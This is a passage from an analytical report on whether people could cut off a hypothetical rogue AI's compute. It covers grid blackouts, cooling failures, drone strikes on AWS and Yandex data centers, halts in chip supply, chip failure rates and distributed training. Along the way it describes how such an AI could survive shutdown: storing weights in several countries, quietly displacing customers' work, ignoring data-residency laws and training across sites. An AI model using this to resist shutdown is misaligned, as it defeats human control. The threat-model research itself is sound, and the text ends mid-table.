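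Fuel would be harder to find in a nationwide blackout. American data centers drew about 22 gigawatts on average in 2024. Running them all on diesel would take about 130 million liters a day, roughly a fifth of what Americans normally use. Hospitals, water companies and trucks would need diesel too, and refineries might have no power to make more. But an AI that kept only a tenth of the data centers running would need about 2% of the country's usual supply, and less if some of those sites had their own permanent power plants.

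### Backup power in Northern Virginia

Northern Virginia is the world's busiest data center market, and large numbers of its data centers have switched to backup power on several occasions. In July 2024, about 60 disconnected from the grid at once after equipment failed on a power line, according to DCD's *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, puts the lost demand at about 1,500 megawatts in its *Incident Review Large Load Loss* and attributes the disconnection to the data centers' own equipment.

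About 40 data centers did the same in February 2025, when another line malfunctioned. Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, report that these data centers had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, puts the data centers' power use at about 1,500 megawatts in each event. Blunt and Hiller put the number of data centers in the July 2024 event at about 70 rather than 60.

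The largest event so far came on July 22, 2026, when data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched to their generators after a mechanical failure on a power line. Total demand on the grid fell by almost 4%. When that much demand disappears, power plants briefly produce more electricity than customers use, and the grid's voltage and frequency rise. Operators reduced generation and brought the system back within its normal limits in nine minutes. The standards allow 30 minutes.

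The grid had enough electricity, and its protective equipment had handled the fault correctly. A PJM manager said the data centers should have stayed connected, but their owners had set them to disconnect at small changes in voltage to protect the computers. In July 2026 federal regulators ordered the first enforceable reliability standards for such customers. PJM expects rules in 2027 on how much disturbance a data center must tolerate.

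These events suggest that a short interruption of grid power would have little effect on an AI. Thirty-eight large AI sites could run on 3,800 megawatts, and PJM's account mentions no loss of computing. But the data centers had hardly begun to use their fuel, so the events are poor evidence of how data centers would manage in a week-long blackout.

### How much backup a site buys

Engineers write N for the amount of equipment a site needs at full load. If a site needs ten generators and has exactly ten, it has N. With eleven it has N+1, so it can lose any one and still run at full load. A 2N site has two complete power systems, each able to run the whole site.

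One spare generator makes a shortfall much less likely. Suppose each generator fails to start 1% of the time, independently of the others. All ten generators at the N site will start in only about 90% of blackouts (0.99^10), so the site will fall short in nearly one blackout in ten. The N+1 site falls short only if at least two of its eleven generators fail, which happens in about one blackout in 190.

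Companies pay for backup power because their customers can't tolerate interruptions. A bank that runs its payments in the cloud would not accept 20 hours a year without them. A company training an AI model might, because 20 hours is only 0.23% of a year and the run can resume from its last save. The company would also lose the work done since that save and some time restarting, but a second complete power system could cost more than all these losses. Some AI training sites therefore have fewer generators than an ordinary cloud site of the same size, or back up only the storage, the network and enough other equipment to shut down safely.

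If a site has no generators to back up its AI chips, the chips shut down when its batteries run out, or immediately if it has no batteries. The chips would still be intact, so the site could resume work soon after grid power returned.

### When the cooling stops

If the cooling fails while the chips keep working, a liquid-cooled rack heats up very quickly. Suppose the rack produces 120 kilowatts of heat and its cooling loop holds 100 liters of water. Warming a liter of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so in each minute the water warms by

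(120 kJ/s × 60 s) / (100 × 4.2 kJ/°C) ≈ 17°C.

Most chips have to stay below roughly 100°C, which gives a dense rack at full load a couple of minutes after cooling stops. An older, air-cooled rack might produce a tenth as much heat, and the air, walls and cabinets of a large room absorb some of it, so staff have longer to respond. Some operators of dense sites gain time by keeping tanks of cold water and running the pumps on batteries.

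Sensors in each chip measure its temperature. Above a set limit, the chip slows down to produce less heat, and if the temperature keeps rising, it turns off. Losing cooling therefore usually interrupts computing without damaging the chips. Once the cooling is repaired, restarting and testing the machines takes some hours. The repair itself could take weeks if it needs a part that nobody has in stock.

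A site that loses half its cooling can keep more than half its compute by slowing its chips. A slower chip can run at a lower voltage, so the power it uses to compute falls roughly with the cube of its speed. At 80% of full speed, it would use about 51% of the power (0.8³) and produce about 51% of the heat. Real chips save less, because memory and other parts use power at any speed and the voltage can fall only so far. Even so, an AI short of cooling would usually do better to slow all its chips than to turn half of them off. Slowing them would also make generator fuel last longer.

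### Why redundancy works better against accidents

Serious failures still happen, and they seem to be getting more common. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reports on data from the Energy Incident Register. The number of data centers has also grown, but probably not by enough to explain a doubling, since two years of growth at the 2025 rate would increase their electricity use by only 37%. Better reporting may account for some of the rest. Even if the total doubled, the chance of a failure at any one site could have stayed very low.

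Redundancy keeps the chance of losing power low because several systems must fail at once. If each of two independent power systems is out of service 1% of the time, both are out 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%). Adding the second system therefore reduces expected downtime from 88 hours a year to 53 minutes.

The calculation depends on the word "independent." Suppose one failure in ten has a cause that affects both systems, such as a flood or a software error. The two systems are then out together about 0.11% of the time:

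0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%.

That is 11 times as much downtime as before. Buying a third system would hardly help, because the same flood would probably stop that one too.

A deliberate attack is also a common cause that can disable several power systems, since someone who wants to stop a data center has a reason to keep going after damaging one. If attackers had a 50% chance of disabling each system, adding a second would only halve their chance of stopping the site, from 50% to 25%. The second system reduces the risk from accidents a hundredfold, because accidents aren't directed at whichever system is still working. Redundancy can still defeat attackers who have the means for only one attempt.

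Two power systems don't help if the building is destroyed, so cloud companies also spread their work over several sites. They divide a region, such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE), into availability zones. Each zone consists of one or more data centers, far enough from the other zones that one fire or power failure shouldn't stop two of them. According to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026), the zones are meant to back one another up, but customers have to arrange their own backups in more distant places.

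If three zones were each down 0.1% of the time, independently of one another, at least two would be down at the same time for less than two minutes a year. In March 2026, two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE were down at the same time, and neither was back in normal service two months later.

### The attacks on Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, at the start of the war with Iran. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that drones hit two sites in the UAE directly, while a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure there. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

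AWS described damage to the buildings and to the power supply inside them. Putting out the fires also caused water damage. Several large banks in the UAE reported outages, and Careem, a ride-hailing and food delivery app, stopped working. AWS told customers to restore systems from remote backups and move to regions outside the Middle East.

The repairs took longer than expected. At the end of April, AWS said that neither region could yet support its customers' applications. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take nearly half a year. On September 15, more than six months after the attacks, AWS announced that it could not restore resources and data held only in one of the UAE zones. It also could not restore anything held only in Bahrain, where the whole region was offline.

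Christian counted one damaged zone in Bahrain in April. By September, AWS was describing damage in several. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) says this exceeded what the company's multi-zone services were designed to withstand. Customers could therefore lose their data even if they had paid to keep copies in more than one Bahrain zone.

Amazon's customers fared very differently in data, computing capacity and the work itself. They permanently lost any data they had stored only in Bahrain or in the one UAE zone, unless they had copied it out while they still could. Losing data this way would matter little to a rogue AI that had stored its weights in several countries. It could lose records of its plans or of what it had recently learned, though it could back those up too.

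The lost computing capacity would matter more. AWS says it is replacing the damaged infrastructure, but in September it gave no date for restoring service. If each of the three sites had held 0.1% of an AI's compute, losing all three for half a year would have lowered its average compute over the year by 0.15%. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, so overall it was probably adding capacity faster than the drones removed it.

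AWS says that most customers re-established their operations in other regions, using backups or data that had remained accessible. They could do this because other regions had spare capacity. But in Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, the head of a company that works with AWS warns that capacity for AI inference is scarce. If every site were full, an AI that moved its work would have to displace other work. It could displace the work of paying customers, but they might notice.

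Local law requires many banks, hospitals and government agencies to keep their data in the country. Christian says these customers therefore had to wait for the damaged sites to come back online. A rogue AI would presumably ignore such a rule, so these customers' long outages are a poor guide to how long an AI would be out of action.

### The attacks on Yandex

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centers belonging to Yandex, a large Russian technology company, in about a week. Ukraine called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on its own data centers. Two of the sites stopped operating, and the third lost several sections, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026).

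Yandex moved work to its other data centers after the first attack, on October 8. But *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Yandex warned customers they might be unable to start new cloud services, and that a monitoring group found connections to its network had fallen to about 70% of normal. After two more attacks, the problems were much worse. Some people couldn't use the money in their Yandex accounts, and customers in several other countries couldn't order taxis. Outages also affected continuous glucose monitoring services for people with diabetes.

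Cybersecurity experts cited by Meduza said that Russian bot traffic had fallen to 49% of its usual level. Bots act on the internet without a person at the keyboard, as a rogue AI would, so the drop suggests that damage to a few buildings can sharply reduce such activity for a while. An AI that expected an attack might lose less, since it could keep copies running with several companies in different countries.

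Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services by October 29, three weeks after the first attack, according to *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026) in the Russian business daily Vedomosti. At the start of December, *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026), also in Vedomosti, reported that users again had access to 99.99% of the files on Yandex Disk, the company's file storage service.

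Business customers of Yandex Cloud did slightly worse. The company recovered 97.16% of their data and said the rest was lost. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) puts the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes, enough to hold at least 50,000 copies of a model with a trillion weights. But customers who had used the company's backup tools lost nothing, and a single backup would also have saved such a model.

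Experts interviewed by the newspaper Kommersant estimated that replacing the damaged equipment will take about six months, much longer than restoring the services did. During that time Yandex has less spare capacity, so another attack could do more harm than the first. An AI in the same position might seem to have recovered after three weeks but still be short of machines for six months.

The equipment most relevant to AI survived. Yandex trains its language models on three supercomputers, all of which were in the two data centers that stopped operating. Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы* (2026) reports that, according to Yandex, the supercomputers were undamaged and it had moved them by October 26. They were not yet running, but Yandex said they soon would be. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых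 площадках* (2026) reports that the company also decided to put them at separate sites, so one attack will be less likely to stop all three.

Stopping a data center doesn't necessarily destroy its chips. If they are intact, the AI loses them only until someone installs them in another building with enough power and cooling. That seems to have taken weeks rather than months for three supercomputers. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips would be much harder to move, because few other buildings could supply the power.

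Iran and Ukraine caused this damage with military drones. People without such weapons would find it much harder to damage three large data centers in a week. They might interrupt a site's grid supply, but the Virginia events suggest that the site would keep running with almost no pause. The months of lost capacity in the Gulf and Russia are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of what low-tech sabotage could do.

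However, recovery could take longer if workers refused to help. Yandex needed technicians and drivers to move its supercomputers, and Amazon needs builders and electricians to replace what it lost in the Gulf. Without such workers, even undamaged chips might sit unused for lack of power.

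## Stopping chip production and wearing down the chips already installed

Yandex and Amazon can replace the machines they lost because factories keep making new ones. If chip production stopped, every chip that failed would be a lasting loss. But the chips already in data centers would keep working, so at first an AI would lose only its expected growth.

That growth has been very fast. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's AI compute in January at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips equal to another 2 million, according to *AI chips*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

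### Why so few companies make AI chips

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that provide most of the world's AI compute. All of them except Huawei rely mainly on TSMC to manufacture their most advanced processors, and TSMC also does much of the packaging. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. The purest gases and minerals also come from a few suppliers.

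Cost is the main reason. An advanced fab can cost more than $20 billion, and its equipment goes out of date within years, so it has to run close to full capacity to pay for itself. The company with the most orders can afford the next generation of machines first. It also gets the most practice at finding defects, so more of its chips work, which brings in more customers.

A halt at one of these companies could therefore stop production of most new AI chips. It would also hurt people, because the same industry makes chips for phones, cars and medical equipment. Because a day's stoppage is so expensive, the companies have prepared for disasters more thoroughly than most businesses.

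### Earthquakes, a hurricane and a helium shortage

Taiwan's earthquakes have tested those preparations. After a magnitude 6.4 earthquake on January 21, 2025, TSMC resumed normal production within a few days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025). After a stronger earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment working again within 10 hours and all of it by the end of the third day, according to TrendForce.

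The company did have to throw away partly processed silicon wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* gives an early estimate of up to 20,000 wafers affected in January 2025. Advanced chips take months to make, so a customer whose nearly finished wafers were thrown away might have waited months for replacements, even though the fab restarted in days.

TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* puts the losses after insurance at about NT$3 billion for the 2024 earthquake and NT$5.3 billion for the 2025 one. The second loss (over $150 million) equals a little more than half a day's sales, based on the NT$293 billion in revenue that TSMC (2025) reported for that January.

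Neither earthquake caused structural damage to the fabs, and the employees wanted to get them running again. The quick recoveries are therefore poor evidence of how long a wrecked fab would stay closed. Building and equipping a new one usually takes years.

Shortages of materials have had little effect. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene stopped work at an American source of the very pure quartz used to make crucibles for melting silicon. Production resumed about two weeks later, and no general chip shortage followed.

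The war with Iran has caused a much longer disruption. Chipmakers use helium to carry heat away from wafers because it conducts heat well and doesn't react with other materials. The war has cut off about 30% of the world's supply, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported in November. Taiwan looked especially exposed because it bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

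Buyers found other suppliers within months. By July the United States had become the largest source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). The same month, China temporarily banned helium exports to protect its own supply. In *China's temporary helium export ban*, Hsiao (2026) expected the ban to tighten the market further. One Japanese supplier raised its prices by more than 30%, according to *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%* (Chiang, 2026). Supply was still under threat in October, when CBS News covered it in *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026).

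AI chip production kept growing during the helium shortage. The compute in Broadcom's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Output might have grown faster with plenty of helium, but a 30% loss of the gas clearly did not cut AI chip output by 30%. An AI chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so its makers can outbid most other users of helium.

Stocks of materials also help, and they last longer in a partial shortage than in a complete one. A factory with 60 days' supply of a material can run for 60 days if deliveries stop. If it loses only 30% of its deliveries, the same stock fills the gap for 200 days (60 ÷ 0.3), which may be long enough to find another supplier.

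### A halt would first cost the AI its growth

The compute in the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI finds some signs that growth is slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. In 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, the compute sold grew roughly sixfold.

Those figures describe new chips. The total stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Suppose it would have kept tripling every year, but production stops and 10% of the chips fail each year. The AI would have 90% of its original compute after one year instead of 300%, and 81% after two years instead of 900%.

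Counting chips this way probably understates the loss, because newer chips are also better suited to running AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold.

How much a halt in chip production would hurt a rogue AI depends on whether its plan required more compute. If it needed far more to design and run millions of robots, a halt could delay it for years. If it already had enough to win, the halt would come too late. People would also lose the growth in compute, including any new chips for AI systems that were helping them.

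The effect would also be delayed. Chips in warehouses and half-built data centers would keep coming into use for months. Epoch AI assumes a delay of about three months between a chip's sale and its first use. Three months of sales at the average rate for 2025 equaled about 17% of the compute that existed at the end of that year. Installing that many chips would more than offset a year of failures at a 10% annual rate. The AI's compute would rise at first, and would take about a year and a half to fall back to its starting level.

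### How quickly the remaining chips would disappear

If a share f of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is

(1 − f)^t.

At 10% a year, half are left after about six and a half years. The outcome depends heavily on the failure rate:

| Chips failing each year | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half are left after |
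|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 97% | 84% | 70% | 19 years |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% | 3.1 years |
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 3% | 1.9 years |

Even at 30%, a six-month halt would remove only about a sixth of the chips. A short halt would therefore do very little to reduce an AI's current compute, however much it slowed growth.

The formula assumes that old chips are no more likely to fail than new ones. If chips wear out with age, the losses start later and then come faster. Epoch AI uses an average life of five years, with about two-thirds of chips failing between 3.5 and 6.5 years. Under that assumption, about 9% of one-year-old chips would fail in the next two years, compared with 19% at a steady 10% a year. But half would fail within four years and nearly all within seven.

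The stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. If chips fail mainly from wear, an AI would keep almost all of its compute for several years and then face a sudden shortage.

### What operators of large clusters have recorded

Most published failure rates count interruptions to computing jobs, which don't always mean that a chip has died. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days by Epoch AI's count, equivalent to about 11% of the chips per year. SpaceDaily reports a rate of 9% from the same project, which matches the 220 interruptions that Lockwood lists for faulty GPUs and their memory. Many of those chips may have returned to service after a reset or repair, so Epoch AI treats the figures as setting a minimum for how long chips last.

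*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 24,000 older A100 GPUs at Meta over 11 months. One cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day and the other 2.34. With eight GPUs in each server, the higher rate comes to about 0.3 failures per GPU per year, but it includes bad network links, storage problems and software bugs. Over the year, the daily rate in the cluster with more failures varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 per 1,000 servers, and one of the peaks came from network links on a handful of servers. Chips don't wear out seven times as fast in one month as in another, so most of the variation must have other causes.

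Large jobs can also tolerate frequent failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Hardware caused 78% of them, yet the job spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. Operators need spare machines for this. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, estimated that larger systems would need 5% to 20% more GPUs than the work requires.

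The oldest detailed records of GPU failures come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses them to support a failure rate of about 30% a year, based on an average of 2.8 years before a failure. That rate is hard to reconcile with the cleaned records in *SSH-Net* (2026), where only 22% of 19,319 GPUs ever had either of the two main types of failure. At 30% a year, more than 90% of the original GPUs would have failed within seven years.

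One possible explanation is that the 2.8 years is an average for only the GPUs that failed. If every GPU had run for seven years, a total failure rate of 22% would mean about 3.5% a year. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, since some GPUs were replacements that ran for only two or three years.

Old chips can work well even after their first owners discard them. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a year of running a cluster built from 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a reset. The other eight required replacing five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. Less than 1% of the GPUs needed replacing, although the team had tested them first and rejected the bad ones.

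The other seven parts matter too, since a working GPU is useless in a broken server. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, where many repairs require the manufacturer. If those rates apply to whole servers, as the paper seems to imply, 22% to 46% would be out of service after a year without repairs. Technicians could keep many servers running with parts from broken ones. An AI without technicians might lose compute several times as fast as its chips wore out.

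### Five years or several decades

AI Impacts estimates that GPUs last about five to seven years. Shilov reports an unnamed Google engineer's claim that data center GPUs last one to three years, and some investors quoted by SpaceDaily expect two or three. Commenters on an online forum, however, have argued that well-kept chips would last for decades, particularly if they were not in constant use.

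Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the end of a chip's life. The investors care mainly about profit, and a chip can lose 85% to 90% of its market value within four years because better ones come out. Companies often retire GPUs after about three years for the same reason. An AI that couldn't get new chips would keep using the old ones.

Supercomputers are good evidence against the shortest estimates of how long chips last. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that Summit, Titan's successor, ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024. He found no sign that its operators had to buy another 27,000. But today's AI chips use more power and run hotter than a V100, so they may not last as long.

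Some evidence also suggests that chips last longer when they are kept cool and lightly used. GPUs at the top of Titan's cabinets failed more often than those at the bottom, and earlier research had linked the failures to heat. Meta's staff replaced GPUs about three times as often in the cluster with the higher failure rate, possibly because its work put more strain on them. Cool, lightly used chips could therefore plausibly last well over seven years, but nobody has run modern AI chips for long enough to show that they would last for decades.

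A chip run slowly to reduce wear does less work each year. Its expected lifetime output is roughly its speed divided by its yearly chance of failure. If running at half speed halves the failure rate, the chip lasts twice as long and does the same total work. The AI gets more total work from a chip at half speed only if the failure rate falls by more than half. Chips in storage, however, keep most of their life for later.

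Whether chips last seven years or thirty matters most if the AI has to learn to make new ones by itself. Lee thinks people would quite possibly need decades to restart the fabs without their current workers. If an AI took 20 years to learn to make chips, an annual failure rate of 10% would leave it with 12% of its original chips, while a rate of 3.5% would leave it with 49%.

Each retired chip would help an AI less than a new one. When Cao and colleagues ran a language model with 70 billion weights, their 128 V100s together produced about 4% as much text per second as eight of Nvidia's newer B200s. The V100s also caused about 40 times the carbon emissions for the same amount of text, mostly because they used much more electricity. An AI that relied on such chips would be easier to stop by cutting its power.

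### China's separate supply

A halt in Taiwan would not end the world's production of AI chips. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, and Chinese fabs can make them without TSMC. According to Epoch AI's import data, about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to China, including the chips China makes itself, while 72% has gone to the United States.

China's chip output is limited, though. Export controls have kept the most advanced lithography machines out of the country, so its fabs must print fine circuits with older equipment, which takes more steps and tends to produce fewer working chips. Controls on high-bandwidth memory also limit output. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center.

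Even a small surviving supply of new chips could keep the AI's compute from running out. The chips added in 2025 made up about two-thirds of the compute in use at the end of that year, so replacing a 10% yearly loss would take only about 15% of 2025's production. If China could keep making a tenth of 2025's production each year, and the AI could get all of those chips, they would replace two-thirds of the first year's failures. The AI's compute would shrink more and more slowly and level off at about two-thirds of where it started.

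That probably overestimates the AI's compute, because China's 10% share includes imported chips. If Chinese fabs could make only half as much, compute would level off at about one-third. But China might expand production, especially if chips from elsewhere were no longer available. People would have to stop production in both China and Taiwan for many years to reduce an AI's compute to almost nothing.

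## Whether AI computing is concentrated enough to be cut off

Even without new chips, an AI could keep running for years on the ones it had. It would lose compute much faster if most of those chips were in a few buildings that people could shut down. AI compute is highly concentrated by country and by owner, but much less by building.

### How AI compute is distributed

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, put the American share at almost three-quarters in May 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that Europe has about 5%. Late in 2026, estimates of the American lead over China ranged from seven times as much compute, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, to nine times, in Parrack (2026), *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

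China also has few of the very largest sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 huge AI data centers in July, some still under construction, and that only three were in China. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to a November estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). The estimate is based on satellite images and chip sales, and given the margin of error for the Chinese site, the figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%.

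Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The owners often rent their chips to others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, which rents most of its compute, used about 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of it together. A rogue AI that took over every chip its developer used would therefore have had a minority of the world's compute.

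AI computing could quickly become more concentrated. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's total today and quadruple their compute every year while that total triples, they will have about 80% within five years.

Individual data centers hold much smaller shares. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American data centers with about 15% of global AI compute. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%, or about 0.5% each on average. The share covered rose largely because Epoch AI added sites. The sites vary widely in size, from under 50 megawatts to more than 1,000.

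Even the largest site has only a few percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Cottier and Bye's comparison implies that it has the capacity of about 1.1 million H100s. Liang's figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100s in July, so the largest site would have roughly 2.5%. In December 2025 the largest sites each had just under 2%. The share has changed little because the record for a single site and the world total have both been doubling every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

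### Why companies build huge sites, and why they don't build only one

Training is the main technical reason to put chips close together. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain that chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same cluster exchange tens. A home internet connection is about a thousand times slower than the links between servers. A large site also lets one team of technicians maintain all the machines.

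Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a 100-megawatt American data center one year late would cost its owner more than $500 million over the life of the site. Doubling the price of electricity would cost the owner less. Companies therefore have a strong reason to build wherever they can get permits and a grid connection soonest, and to enlarge sites that already have both.

*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) compares 85 countries and finds that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12% to 20%, because chips make up most of the cost and sell at similar prices everywhere. Many countries could therefore host AI data centers at a reasonable cost. But small differences in regulation, financing and trust can matter more than cheap power, and these differences favor the countries where companies already build.

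But companies have a reason to spread AI computing out, because it is hard to get enough power from the grid in one place for a very large training run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could split a 10-gigawatt training run among a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. However, Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

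Governments also want compute in their own countries. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a Chinese program to expand the country's computing capacity. A year after the program began, China had 633 large data centers, though that count covers ordinary computing as well as AI. France and Australia have plans for gigawatt-scale AI sites.

Amazon's losses in the Gulf showed that war gives companies a reason not to rely on one region. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United Arab Emirates among the top two places to build, but fourth if war delays its projects by a year and a half. Yet AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* reported in September 2026, six months after the strikes, that American technology companies were still considering moving some of their computing abroad, and that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were competing for it.

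Being close to users is a weaker reason to spread out AI data centers. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back. That delay matters in a fast video game, but someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice it.

### Training in several places at once

In the simplest way of training a model across several sites, each site has a full copy of the model and uses a different part of the training text to calculate how the weights should change. All the sites combine their results before any of them takes the next step. There are about as many changes as weights, so the sites must exchange an enormous amount of data at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way over home internet connections would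 take about 5,000 years.

A method called DiLoCo avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes, so they communicate up to 500 times less often. The copies diverge between exchanges, which makes the training somewhat less effective. The sites can also shorten each message by rounding the numbers or sending only the most important changes.

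The loss grows with the number of sites. In experiments, reaching the same result took 1.5 times as much compute with eight sites as with one. If every further eightfold increase multiplied the compute needed by the same factor, training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much compute as training in one place. Nobody has tested the method at anything close to that scale.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centers from volunteers who pool their computers over the internet. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google linked its own data centers in four regions of the United States to train a model with 12 billion weights, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In a separate comparison, models trained with the new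 method averaged 64.1% on standard tests, compared with 64.4% for the usual method.

Google's system can also survive the loss of a whole group of chips. When the researchers deliberately caused hardware failures, the remaining groups kept training and the lost ones rejoined later. In simulations with very frequent failures, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 27% for the conventional method. An AI that trained this way could lose one of its data centers and keep training in the others, but more slowly.

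Training on volunteers' computers also works, but on a smaller scale. Avraham and colleagues trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over the internet in 40 days, using 330 computers, most of them with consumer GPUs. Computers joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times. The run processed 63% as much text per unit of compute as a conventional cluster of H100s would have.

At the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest models overall. Epoch AI found that the compute used for internet training was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. At those rates, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, mainly because volunteers probably can't gather enough chips. A rogue AI that already controlled dozens of data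 centers wouldn't need volunteers, so Google's experiment is a better guide to what it could do.

### Why finished models are easier to spread out

Copies of a finished model can each do their own task without exchanging data. A model with a trillion weights fits on one or two servers with the newest AI chips. Even a copy that wrote 100 words a second would send less than a kilobyte of text a second, which almost any internet connection could carry.

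Large teams of AI copies need to coordinate, but they can do so by messaging one another, as people in different offices do. If a site closed, they would lose some time and perhaps some unfinished work. The copies at other sites could keep working, whereas the chips in a conventional training run would all have to stop.

Some newer kinds of training fall between these two cases. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training then adjusts the model's weights to favor the successful ones. Making the attempts is inference, so it can happen in many places. In one project, INTELLECT-2, the computers making the attempts used four times as much compute as those adjusting the weights, according to Epoch AI. An AI that had lost its largest sites might therefore keep improving by using one modest site to adjust the weights and many small ones to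 make the attempts.

### What would remain without the largest sites

Shutting down all 86 sites that Epoch AI was tracking in September 2026 would leave about 56% of the world's AI compute running. Total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so the shutdown would return the world to the amount it had about six months earlier. AI compute is probably more concentrated than this suggests, because some of the remaining 56% was in other large sites that Epoch AI had not yet covered.

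The shutdown would still make it much harder for companies to train larger models. They would lose many of the sites where they can run hundreds of thousands of chips together, and would have to use smaller clusters or slower links. But each copy of a finished model needs only a server or two, so the remaining servers could still run a very large number of copies.

Suppose ten equal sites hold half of an AI's compute, and another thousand equal sites hold the other half. Each large site then has 5% of the total, and each small one has 0.05%.

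| Compute people want to take offline | Large sites closed | Small sites closed |
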